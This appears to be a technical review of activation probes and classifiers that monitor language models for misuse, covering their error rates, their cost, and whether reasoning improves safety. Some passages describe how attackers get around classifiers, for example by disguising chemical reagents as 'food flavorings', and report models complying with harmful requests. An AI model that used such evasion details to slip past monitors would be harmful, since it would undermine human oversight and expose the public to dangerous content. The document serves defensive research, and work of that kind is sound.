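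| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless inputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 |
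| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 | 20.9 | 9.8 |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
| Final AlphaEvolve design | 9.7 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 32.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 19.7 |

The ten-token window, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further study, solves most of the length problem without long training examples. Adding long examples to the training data worked about as well, even with the ordinary attention probe, but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations of million-token inputs don't fit in the chips' memory and the software has to keep moving them in and out.

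A developer who tests a probe only on data like its training data could easily choose the wrong design. On public classification datasets whose training and test examples came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983 and the ten-token window had 0.979. The developer couldn't tell from those scores that the ordinary attention probe will miss 88% of attacks in long inputs.

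Kramár and colleagues also paired their probe with the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe alone decides when its score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and Flash decides the cases in between. Sending Flash about 8% of inputs gave a lower overall error than either detector alone, though the error bars are wide. Flash can correct the probe on an unfamiliar input only when the score falls between the thresholds, so it never sees an attack that scores below the lower one, as a heavily diluted attack might.

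This work informed Google's deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. The error rates in the table come from the test sets and may differ in the live service.

### Many turns, agents and other languages

The new designs helped less with conversations that start innocently and become malicious over several turns. The ten-token window missed 26% of these attacks and flagged 11% of long security discussions that stayed harmless. The maximum of a moving average missed only 5% of the attacks but flagged three quarters of the harmless discussions. The training data contained just 41 multi-turn attacks, which may be part of the problem. Flash, a language model that can read the whole conversation, also had difficulty, missing 14% of the attacks and flagging 20% of the harmless discussions.

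An operator can run the probe again at every turn. Activations on the latest message can draw on everything earlier in the conversation, so the probe's score for that message may reflect how the conversation has developed. Pooling over only that message's tokens would keep a harmless opening from diluting the score, although Kramár and colleagues did not test this.

An agent's transcript can be long and split over many turns, and much of its text comes from tools instead of people. A server log may be full of words like "kill", "attack" and "failed" even when nothing is wrong. Evidence on how well probes handle such text is limited. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), probes flagged about 75% of the steps at which gpt-oss-20B should have called a tool but didn't. The transcripts came from the same dataset as the training examples, so this figure measures performance on familiar inputs. The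 result also covers only missed tool calls, which are usually mistakes rather than dangers.

With agents, the operator also needs to know whether activations provide useful information beyond the visible record of what the agent has read and done. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a test that compares three monitors: one using the visible history, one using activations and one using both. In two of its settings, the visible-history monitor is a strong baseline because it includes forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. An operator could run the same comparison before relying on a probe to trigger reasoning in an agent.

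There is even less evidence on how probes transfer between languages. Tillman and Mossing's probes trained on English had mixed results on other languages, which suggests that an operator should test each language separately.

Deliberate evasion is harder to handle than any of these accidental shifts. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

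### Probes that learn the wrong thing

A probe can also fail on a short, plain request that is simply worded differently from the training examples. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained each probe on last-token activations from one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. Every probe was at least 98.8% accurate on held-out requests from the same collections. On two harmful collections not used in training, the probes recognised only 0% to 43% of the requests as harmful.

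Probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions, a collection of harmful requests, had the worst results. On Llama-3.1-70B, such a probe was 99.4% accurate on requests like those in its training data, but it flagged only 0.4% of the requests in AdvBench, another harmful collection. The probe had likely learned to tell questions from instructions, because the harmful training examples were questions and many of the harmless ones were instructions. It would then classify AdvBench's requests as harmless, since they are instructions.

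Wang and colleagues used several controls to test what their probes had learned. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, so a probe could have done well there without detecting harm. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes flagged most of these rewrites as harmful, which a probe that detected harm should not have done. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the innocent rewrites to change their structure as well, the probes stopped flagging them.

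The table shows the percentage of correct decisions by probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions.

| Model | Original data | Innocent rewrites | Paraphrased innocent rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The middle column is strong evidence that these probes relied on sentence structure. The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probes in the first experiment passed nearly everything unfamiliar, harmful or not. These probes may have passed the paraphrases only because the paraphrases were unfamiliar. A better test would have been to paraphrase harmful requests and check whether the probes still caught them.

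The probes also gave false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contained dangerous-sounding words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Probing an earlier layer or replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network made little difference. Yet when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether requests were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four collections. The probes had therefore picked up something easier than the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, which the models were able to make.

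Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, using a task unrelated to harm. They gave 750 problems to Qwen3-14B, in three equal groups labelled as deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the group with 100% accuracy. But each group came from a different benchmark, so the probe might have recognised the benchmark instead. When the researchers used regression to remove the part of the activations predictable from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

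The method largely guaranteed that fall. All the deductive problems, and no others, came from one benchmark, so removing all trace of the benchmark also removes all trace of the label. The probe would have dropped to chance even if the model did represent the three kinds of reasoning separately. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the control may remove genuine signal. Their result does show that this kind of dataset can't settle whether the model represents them separately. The same problem affects a harm probe whose dangerous examples all come from one collection and whose harmless examples all come from another, which is how Wang and colleagues trained theirs, following earlier studies.

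### Why high-stakes probes seem to transfer better

McKenzie and colleagues trained their high-stakes probe only on synthetic messages, yet it had a high AUROC on outside collections. Recognising where a message came from, the shortcut that misled the harm probes, would not have helped this probe, because the same model wrote both classes of training message and every test collection contained both classes.

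The two sets of results also use different measures. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks the cases, whereas Wang and colleagues count correct decisions at a fixed threshold. A probe could rank every unfamiliar attack above every harmless request but still score every attack below its threshold, which would give an AUROC of 1 and a detection rate of 0%. Some of the collapse may therefore come from a badly placed threshold, but the probes' reaction to innocent rewrites suggests that the threshold doesn't explain all of it.

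How well a probe works on new kinds of input may also depend on the concept it detects. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compares probes for high stakes, for replies that could hurt someone, and for replies that follow the user's instruction. For each concept, it divides the examples into four to six kinds of conversation, trains a probe on one kind and tests the probe on the others. The table gives the median AUROC for examples written by language models and for examples from existing datasets.

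| Concept | Generated examples | Existing examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High stakes | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

High-stakes conversations seem to have something in common that a probe can detect after training on only one kind. Harmful replies are harder to recognise, partly because most of Checkervarty's test sets pair the same prompt with a harmful reply and a harmless one, so the probe can't tell them apart by topic. The results support using high stakes as the target for a trigger, though the high-stakes tests reuse four of McKenzie and colleagues' collections and GPT-4o's labels.

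The surface-cue failures therefore seem to come more from narrow training data than from any limit on what probes can detect. A high-stakes probe may still fail to transfer, and Bajwa and Poesio's similar probe did much worse on one of the same collections.

### When the model changes

Developers often change a model after release, but a probe is trained on the activations of one version. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then changed the models without retraining the probes. Some changes were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The others were forms of fine-tuning, which trains the model further, in this case by adding small sets of extra weights.

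Quantization did little harm to the probes, but fine-tuning often did. Duan defined a large drop as a loss of at least 0.05 in AUROC. After quantization, between 0.8% and 3.3% of the tests showed a large drop, depending on the method. After fine-tuning, 43% to 54% showed one, and about one test in seven ended with an AUROC below 0.70. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports that ordinary probes got clearly worse after the researchers fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests, while quantization alone had no comparable effect.

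Across all the changes, harmfulness probes had a large drop in performance in 36% of tests, and high-stakes probes in 21%. The high-stakes figure comes from clean synthetic sentences, so it may not hold for real traffic. AUROC also understates how much these changes hurt a probe used as a trigger. The median high-stakes probe lost only 0.014 in AUROC, but the median loss in the share of cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate was 12 percentage points.

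The information usually survives, but in a slightly different direction in the activations. When Duan trained new probes on the changed models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The old probes can also be repaired without labels. The operator runs the same ordinary texts through the original and changed models, fits a mapping from the changed model's activations to the original's, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 damaged probes in the repair experiment. To count as repaired, a probe only had to recover half of its lost AUROC, but the harmfulness probes returned to their original level.

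Both models were small, and every changed version kept the architecture of the original. A new generation of a model can have activations of a different length. The old probe then won't run, but that is easy to notice. After modest fine-tuning, the detection rate may drop by a third, and this is harder to notice because the old probe still returns plausible scores and the trigger still fires occasionally.

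### Keeping a probe reliable

The developer should therefore keep the labelled texts, run them through every new model version and refit the probe before release. They should also choose a new threshold each time, because the same threshold can produce a different false-alarm rate on the new activations.

New training examples help a probe most when they differ in kind from the old ones. In Checkervarty's experiments, about 7 to 11 generated examples of a given kind were enough for half of the improvement on that kind, whichever concept the probe was for. When all kinds were mixed together, high-stakes probes needed a median of 22 examples to reach half of the improvement. Instruction-following probes needed 164, because training them on one kind of example helped little with the others. Before seeing any real traffic, a developer can check how well training carries over between kinds by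 labelling each example with its kind and testing a probe trained on one kind on the rest. If the probe does poorly, the developer needs training examples of every kind the service is likely to receive.

Each source should also supply both dangerous and harmless examples, in similar wording and format. Otherwise the probe can learn to recognise the source. A good test is to leave one source out of training and test the probe on it. The developer can also replace the dangerous content in some test requests with innocent content, as Wang and colleagues did, and check that the probe's score falls.

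Test sets need to include real traffic. Kramár and colleagues trained on harmless prompts from one Google service and tested on harmless prompts from another, after removing personal information from both. Their validation set had no harmless coding prompts, while the harmless short prompts in the test set were all about coding, so the test measured whether the threshold would still work on a different kind of task. Real attacks are too rare to collect this way, so the researchers had to use attacks that security experts had selected or written, or that a model had generated. Results are more useful when the developer reports them separately for long inputs, conversations, tool output and each language. If long inputs made up 1% of the test attacks, missing all of them would lower a probe's overall detection rate by only one percentage point.

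No test set covers everything users will send, so the operator also has to check requests that the probe lets through, as OpenAI does with its random 5% sample. A reviewer can read the request and the answer afterwards, so this check adds no delay.

Such checks find common gaps faster than rare ones. Suppose a reviewer reads 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged requests and finds nothing dangerous. Assuming the reviewer would have recognised a dangerous request, the operator can be 95% confident that no more than about one unflagged request in 1,000 is dangerous. A service with a million requests a day could still miss nearly 1,000 dangerous ones daily. Sampling more heavily from very long inputs, agent transcripts and less common languages would find gaps there sooner, but the operator would need to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the overall miss rate. The developer can add missed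 cases found this way to the training data for the next version of the probe.

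## What does a probe cost compared with an output classifier?

A probe needs about a millionth of the computation of a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters, because it reuses activations the model has already computed. This difference matters less in a system that forces reasoning, because the reasoning takes far more computation than either detector. The total depends mostly on how often the probe fires.

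### Counting the operations

For each token, a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B multiplies each of 8,192 activations by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about 16,000 operations. A language model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. A language-model classifier with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token, roughly 980,000 times as many as the probe.

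McKenzie and colleagues arrive at their "six orders of magnitude" in the same way. The ratio is about 120,000 for a 1B classifier and 8.5 million for a 70B one. Their estimate also leaves out the computation the classifier uses to attend to earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text. For Llama-3.1-8B, attention adds about 7% at 4,000 tokens, the longest input in their data. At 100,000 tokens, it would take more computation than the rest of the classifier, while the probe would still need 16,000 operations per token.

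A probe that reads every layer needs more computation than one that reads a single layer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 377,000 operations per token for an every-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B, compared with 8 billion for a small classifier based on Gemma 3 4B. They assume that the 27B model has 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, but McKenzie and colleagues list 62 layers of 5,376. With those dimensions the probe needs 667,000 operations per token, which is still 12,000 times fewer than the classifier.

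These ratios are a poor guide to how much an operator saves overall. Llama-3.3-70B needs about 140 billion operations per token, so an 8B classifier that reads everything adds about 11% to the computation. Replacing it with a probe saves nearly all of that 11%. The saving is larger when the probe replaces a bigger monitor. Kramár and colleagues point out that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service.

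The comparison is also fair only if the two detectors perform equally well. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier with 2% of the main model's parameters. For a 70B model, that classifier would have 1.4B parameters, and the probe would need about 170,000 times less computation. In preliminary tests for *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025), probes did better than Llama Guard 3, an 8B classifier from Meta, and better than several larger models prompted to act as monitors.

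### What the count leaves out

McKenzie and colleagues leave out the computation used for training and assume that the activations already exist. That assumption holds only if the operator is already running the model the probe was built for, on the same text in the same format. Anyone else would have to run Llama-3.3-70B just to get its activations, which takes almost nine times as much computation as running an 8B classifier.

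The operator also has to build the probe into the software that serves the model. At two bytes per value, one layer of Llama-3.3-70B produces 16 kilobytes of activations per token, and all 80 layers produce 1.3 megabytes. Storing all of them for a 1,000-token conversation would take 1.3 gigabytes, so the software should compute the score during the model's forward pass and discard the activations.

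The same problem comes up in training. Cunningham and colleagues found that moving saved activations in and out of the chips' fast memory was so slow that it was better to recompute them each time. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving them to disk, which is more practical for their probes because those probes read only one layer. Cunningham and colleagues also found during testing that bugs in the surrounding software could act as effective jailbreaks, so an operator has to test the whole system, including the parts that only pass scores around.

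Training a probe can take about as long as training a classifier. McKenzie and colleagues needed up to two hours on one A100 to train and evaluate a probe, after computing the activations on two H100s. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B as a classifier took them about two hours on one H100. The probe also has to be retrained when the model changes, whereas a text classifier can stay in place because, as Duan notes, it works on prompts and answers.

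The operation count understates the probe's advantage because it leaves out memory. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compares probes on a 3B model with separate classifiers that screen each prompt first. The system's peak memory use was 6.5 to 7.0 gigabytes with a probe, compared with 8.0 gigabytes with a 780-million-parameter classifier and 22.8 gigabytes with Llama Guard 3. The operator has to keep a separate classifier in memory even when no requests are coming in.

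### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system for blocking requests for weapons information is the best-documented example of what a probe saves on real traffic. The first version, by Sharma and colleagues, used one text classifier for prompts and another for answers. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, it increased computation by 23.7% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Attackers could get around it by having the model disguise its answer, such as by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The answer then looked harmless to the answer classifier, which hadn't seen the prompt.

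Cunningham and colleagues built three successors. The first is an "exchange classifier", fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The second is a cascade in which a small text classifier reads every exchange and sends about 10% of them to a larger one. The third, published in January 2026, replaces the small text classifier with a linear probe. The table compares these systems with a rebuilt version of the original.

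| System | Computation (original = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer. If the score crosses a threshold, the system runs a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

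z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

These scores are taken before the sigmoid function, so they can be negative. Suppose the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4. The combined score is −0.7, or a probability of 0.33. If the classifier gives 3 instead, the combined score is 2.45, or a probability of 0.92.

During the month-long trial on real traffic, the full system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal but did not block them. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own rebuilt version of the original system refused only 0.073%. Both intermediate systems refused less traffic than the final one. The probe's clearest benefit is therefore that it saves computation.

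The headline compute saving of more than 40-fold is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems, and much of the saving doesn't come from the probe. A newer text classifier and more efficient software reduce compute by a factor of about three, and putting a small text classifier first reduces it by another factor of 1.8. Replacing that small classifier with a probe gives the remaining factor of eight.

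The last reduction, from 27.8 to 3.5, has two causes. The small text classifier had to read everything, so it accounted for 77% of the cascade's computation, and the probe removes almost all of that. The probe also sends only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, instead of about 10%. Together, these changes give 27.8 × 0.23 × 0.55 = 3.5, the figure in the table. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0.

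In more than 1,700 hours of trying to break the final system, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak (one that draws detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions in the test). The sample is too small to show that the final system is more robust than the cascade of text classifiers, because at the cascade's rate testers would have found only about 1.7 serious vulnerabilities in the same number of attempts.

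### Why a probe and a text classifier work well together

Averaging two detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each detector gives harmless requests an average score of 0 and dangerous ones an average of 3, with random errors of standard deviation 1. If the threshold allows false alarms on 0.1% of harmless requests, either detector alone misses 54% of the dangerous ones. Averaging two detectors with independent errors reduces this to 12%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average still misses 47%.

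Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the larger text classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than the two text classifiers did. Combining the probe with the larger text classifier stopped far more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two text classifiers helped only a little. They used the test data to choose how much weight to give each detector, which would normally inflate the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

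The differences probably arise because a text classifier has to interpret the words, while a probe uses the larger model's interpretation. If an attacker writes in a code that Claude can follow but a smaller classifier can't, Claude's activations may still show what the conversation is about. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, so a text classifier can also correct the probe.

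McKenzie and colleagues found a similar benefit for high-stakes requests. On its own, their fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B classifier did worse than the probe, but combining the two did better than either. Using a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B classifier on only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain worked as well as using it on every case. Adding a probe to their strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, saved computation but did not improve on the monitor's best result.

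A combination also gives an attacker two detectors to fool. Anthropic argues that a model's activations are much harder to manipulate than its answers. McKenzie and colleagues warn that targeted attacks can fool linear probes, though these attacks often require access to the model's weights.

### The cost of forced reasoning

In Anthropic's cascade, a flagged request costs one more run of a text classifier. In the proposed loop, the model also has to write out its reasoning. The expected extra cost per request is

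cost = probe + q × (reasoning + monitor)

where q is the share of requests that the probe flags.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and a probe catches 90% of the dangerous ones with a false-positive rate of 2%. The probe flags 20,880 requests, of which 900 are dangerous and 19,980 are harmless. Although only 4.3% of the flagged requests are dangerous, the model has to reason about just 2.1% of the traffic.

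Suppose the service runs Llama-3.3-70B, and each prompt and each answer is 200 tokens long. A direct answer takes about 56 trillion operations. On a flagged request, the model also writes 600 tokens of reasoning, which takes 84 trillion. An 8B monitor then reads the prompt, reasoning and answer, which takes 16 trillion. Each flag therefore adds 100 trillion operations. The table compares this with other ways to check the same million requests.

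| Check | Extra operations per request, on average | Increase over a direct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on everything | 6.6 million | 0.00001% |
| Probe, then an 8B text classifier on flagged requests | 0.13 trillion | 0.2% |
| Probe, then reasoning and monitor on flagged requests | 2.1 trillion | 3.7% |
| 8B text classifier on everything | 6.4 trillion | 11% |
| Reasoning and monitor on everything | 100 trillion | 179% |

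The proposed loop needs 1/48 of the extra computation of making the model reason every time, but about 16 times as much as a cascade that sends the same flagged requests to a text classifier. That additional computation is wasted unless the forced reasoning catches things the text classifier would miss. Kramár and colleagues report that pairing their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, without forced reasoning, took about a fiftieth of the computation of using Flash on everything.

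In this example, the loop needs more computation than running the 8B text classifier on every request once the probe flags more than 6.4% of traffic. If the model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 600, that threshold falls to about 1.3%, and a 2% false-positive rate would already exceed it. The thresholds are probably even lower when the comparison is by price, since providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

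### False alarms and missed cases

If the service blocked every request that the probe flagged, it would refuse 19,980 harmless requests in a million. That is 40 times as many requests as Anthropic's system would refuse in total. In the proposed loop, a monitor that wrongly blocks 1% of those harmless requests would refuse only about 200.

Suppose the operator lowers the threshold, which raises the probe's detection rate from 90% to 95% and its false-positive rate from 2% to 5%. The probe then flags 50 more dangerous requests and 29,970 more harmless ones. If the monitor detects 80% of the dangerous requests it reads, the loop stops 40 more of them. Each additional request stopped requires about 750 more rounds of forced reasoning, or 450,000 tokens. That may well be worthwhile to prevent help with a biological weapon, but probably not to prevent bad advice about a small purchase.

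The extra computation would rise from 3.7% to 9.1% of a direct answer, close to the 11% for a text classifier on everything.

At the original threshold, the probe misses 100 of the 1,000 dangerous requests, and no later step in the loop can catch them. If the monitor catches 80% of the other 900, the loop stops 720, or 72% of the total. A perfect monitor would raise this only to 90%.

If the model reasoned about every request and the same monitor still caught 80%, it would stop 800 dangerous requests. Using the probe stops 80 fewer but avoids forcing reasoning on 98% of traffic. With the probe, raising the monitor's detection rate from 80% to 90% would increase the number stopped to 810, while raising the probe's rate from 90% to 95% would increase it only to 760. The operator should therefore measure both stages before deciding which one to improve.

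### How much delay each check adds

A probe finishes almost as soon as the model's own pass does. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes a fairly large probe, with 12.6 million parameters, that ran in under a millisecond on an 8B model. The model typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate its output. The probe runs alongside the model, so the total time is roughly that of the slower of the two. A separate classifier that runs before or after the model adds its full running time.

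In *SingProbe Technical Report*, scoring the prompt as well as the answer increased the time to the first token by 0.9% to 2.3% on a model serving up to 32 requests at once. If the model takes half a second to process a prompt, that adds at most about 12 milliseconds.

More elaborate detectors that use a model's internal states can be slower. *ADTGuard* (2026), which checks the output at every token, added about 2.3 milliseconds per token on Qwen3-8B, or nearly half a second over a 200-token answer. A detector called a probe may still be slow, so an operator has to measure the whole system's latency.

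A text classifier doesn't always make the user wait either. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier reads the answer in batches of tokens while the model is still writing. The user waits only if the software holds back each batch until the classifier has checked it. A classifier that must approve the prompt before the model starts always adds a delay, but the delay can be short if the classifier is small.

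Forced reasoning takes much longer than any of these checks, about 13 seconds including the monitor at the speeds assumed earlier. The average over the million requests is only 0.27 seconds, but this is a poor measure of the delay for people whose requests the probe flags. Almost 21,000 users wait an extra 13 seconds, while nearly 980,000 wait hardly any longer than usual.

### When an output classifier is the better choice

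An output classifier is usually the better choice when the harm is visible in the text and the service only has to decide whether to release it. A working recipe for a nerve agent should be blocked regardless of the model's internal state. If an 8B classifier can recognise the recipe reliably, making the model write 600 tokens of reasoning adds compute and delay without improving the decision.

A text classifier may also be the only choice for a company that uses other companies' models. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out that probes can't protect closed models or a service that sends requests to several different ones. A text classifier can cover all of them with the same rules. A probe has to wait for the main model's activations, but a text classifier can reject a prompt before the main model starts to process it, which saves computation when a service receives many abusive requests.

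Some text classifiers don't suit this job. *COGNIT-Guard* notes that many classifiers built from generative language models are much slower than small classifiers, and that safety-trained models often react to sensitive words in harmless prompts.

On a small service, a probe may not save enough compute to justify the engineering work. With the request lengths above, an 8B classifier would need about 64 quadrillion operations to check 10,000 requests a day. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second could do this in under three minutes. At 100 million requests a day, the same classifier would need about 19 such chips running continuously, and a probe would look much more attractive.

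An operator without access to activations can use a small text classifier as the trigger instead. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar first stage at OpenAI, where a fast text classifier identifies conversations about biology and a system that uses more compute then examines them. In the example above, replacing the probe with a 1B classifier would raise the extra computation from 3.7% to about 5.2%, assuming the same error rates. But McKenzie and colleagues' probes outperformed their 1B classifiers, so the small classifier would probably miss more dangerous requests or trigger more unnecessary reasoning.

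## Does switching on reasoning make the answer safer?

Switching on reasoning doesn't reliably make a model's answers safer. In most tests comparing the same model with thinking on and off, the model gave harmful answers somewhat more often with thinking on. Reasoning specifically about possible harm reduces harmful answers, but it often makes the model refuse more harmless requests too. These results come from open models and malicious requests, so they are weaker evidence about frontier models or honest, high-stakes requests.

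### The case for reasoning

A model that answers immediately has little computation to decide whether to help. Reasoning in text first gives it more computation to work out how the answer could be used. If someone asks for a story in which a pharmacist explains, step by step, how to forge a prescription, a model might just write it, but if it reasons first, it could notice that the steps would work equally well outside the story.

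*R1-ACT* (In, Kim et al., 2025) found that models that comply with harmful requests can often tell that the requests are harmful. It tested whether models could distinguish 50 harmful requests from 50 harmless ones, all taken from WildJailbreak, a collection in which many harmful requests are disguised. Two small reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as ordinary chat models. Yet when given harmful requests to answer, the two reasoning models complied with more than 80% of them.

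The researchers then added an instruction before each request, telling the model to decide whether the request was harmful before responding. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered, averaged over two collections. The SafeChain models had extra training on reasoning that a safety classifier had approved.

| Model | Request alone | With the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
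| R1-7B | 80.2 | 54.6 |
| R1-8B | 82.7 | 51.0 |
| SafeChain-7B | 71.4 | 44.7 |
| SafeChain-8B | 72.6 | 37.2 |

This is a large effect for such a short instruction, although the models still answered between 37% and 55% of the harmful requests. The models reasoned in both conditions, so the test measures the benefit of giving the reasoning a particular task, not the effect of switching reasoning on. It also included no harmless requests that sound harmful, so we can't rule out that the instruction made the models more reluctant in general.

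In and colleagues tried to make the behaviour permanent by training models to reason in three steps: restate the problem, assess whether it is harmful, then work on a solution. They used only 1,000 examples, 900 of them harmful, and training an 8B model took 90 minutes on one graphics card. They report fewer harmful answers than with earlier training methods, and fewer refusals of harmless requests.

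Other methods put the safety check later. SafeRemind, which Su-Hyeon Kim and colleagues published in January 2026, tracks the model's uncertainty about its next token as it reasons. It inserts a safety reminder when that uncertainty suggests the model is about to settle on a decision. *Adaptive and Explicit safe*, the training method described earlier, adds its written safety analysis between the ordinary reasoning and the answer.

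### The same model with thinking on and off

To measure the effect of thinking, researchers need to compare the same model with and without it, because reasoning models and chat models usually also differ in their training data. The Qwen3 models are useful here because an operator can turn their thinking on or off without changing the weights.

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, with reasoning on and off. Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier judged whether the answers were harmful. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on four Qwen3 models, using harmful requests from two other collections and a Claude model as the judge. The table shows the percentage of answers judged harmful.

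| Model | Study | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Latif and colleagues | 47.1 | 52.8 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Latif and colleagues | 31.7 | 40.8 | +9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Latif and colleagues | 16.4 | 18.9 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Latif and colleagues | 18.3 | 20.0 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mao and colleagues | 35.4 | 41.4 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Mao and colleagues | 32.3 | 35.6 | +3.3 |
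| Qwen3-32B | Mao and colleagues | 30.9 | 41.5 | +10.6 |

Every change is in the same direction, which is more persuasive than any single row. With 2,000 prompts, chance could easily produce a difference of two or three points, so the 14B result is only modest evidence by itself. Latif and colleagues' 8B result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.0535). The largest model has the biggest rise, so the effect doesn't shrink steadily as models get larger.

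Latif and colleagues also counted the cases in which either the reasoning or the answer contained harmful help. These rose by 5 to 13 points with thinking on. Some increase is expected, because the judge has a second text in which to find something harmful. But the increase matters to any service that displays the reasoning, since a refusal doesn't help much if the user has already read the instructions above it.

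The third test of this kind, *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), had mixed results. It used 1,128 harmful queries, balanced between low, medium and high risk, and had GPT-4o rate how dangerous each answer was and how easily someone could act on it. Thinking made Qwen3-0.6B and the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, riskier. It made the mid-sized models safer, as they refused more often and their answers were harder to act on.

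Gao and colleagues attribute the result for the largest model to an "always-help" tendency, in which the model treats a malicious request as if it had a legitimate purpose. This explanation fits the transcripts they describe, but it covers only one model, so it would be risky to conclude that thinking becomes harmful above a certain size.

The results for the mid-sized models are harder to reconcile with the table above. One possible explanation is that thinking helps with plainly worded requests and hurts with disguised ones, because a disguise gives the model an innocent interpretation to reason towards. The WildJailbreak prompts that Mao and colleagues used are mostly disguised. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the requests in Latif and colleagues' main test were plainer, and harmful answers still rose slightly at 4B and 8B.

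### How much the judge matters

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the automatic judges. Mao and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B with thinking on gave harmful answers to 41.4% of WildJailbreak prompts. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that the same model complied with 86.9% of a set of harmful prompts, four fifths of which came from WildJailbreak. Ri and colleagues counted an answer as compliance unless safety classifiers labelled it a refusal, while Mao and colleagues used Llama Guard, which checks for harmful content. If a model answers a request for a phishing email with general remarks about persuasive writing, Ri and colleagues' method would probably count a failure and Llama Guard would not.

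A judge that makes the same mistakes in both modes would still show the direction of the change. But the comparison could mislead if the judge's scores also depend on something unrelated to safety that thinking changes, such as the length of the answer. Checking a sample against human labels, as Mao and colleagues did, doesn't rule this out unless the researchers check each mode separately. Latif and colleagues partly guard against it by using two further judges. With thinking on, one found more compliance at all four model sizes, and the other gave three of the four models a worse safety grade.

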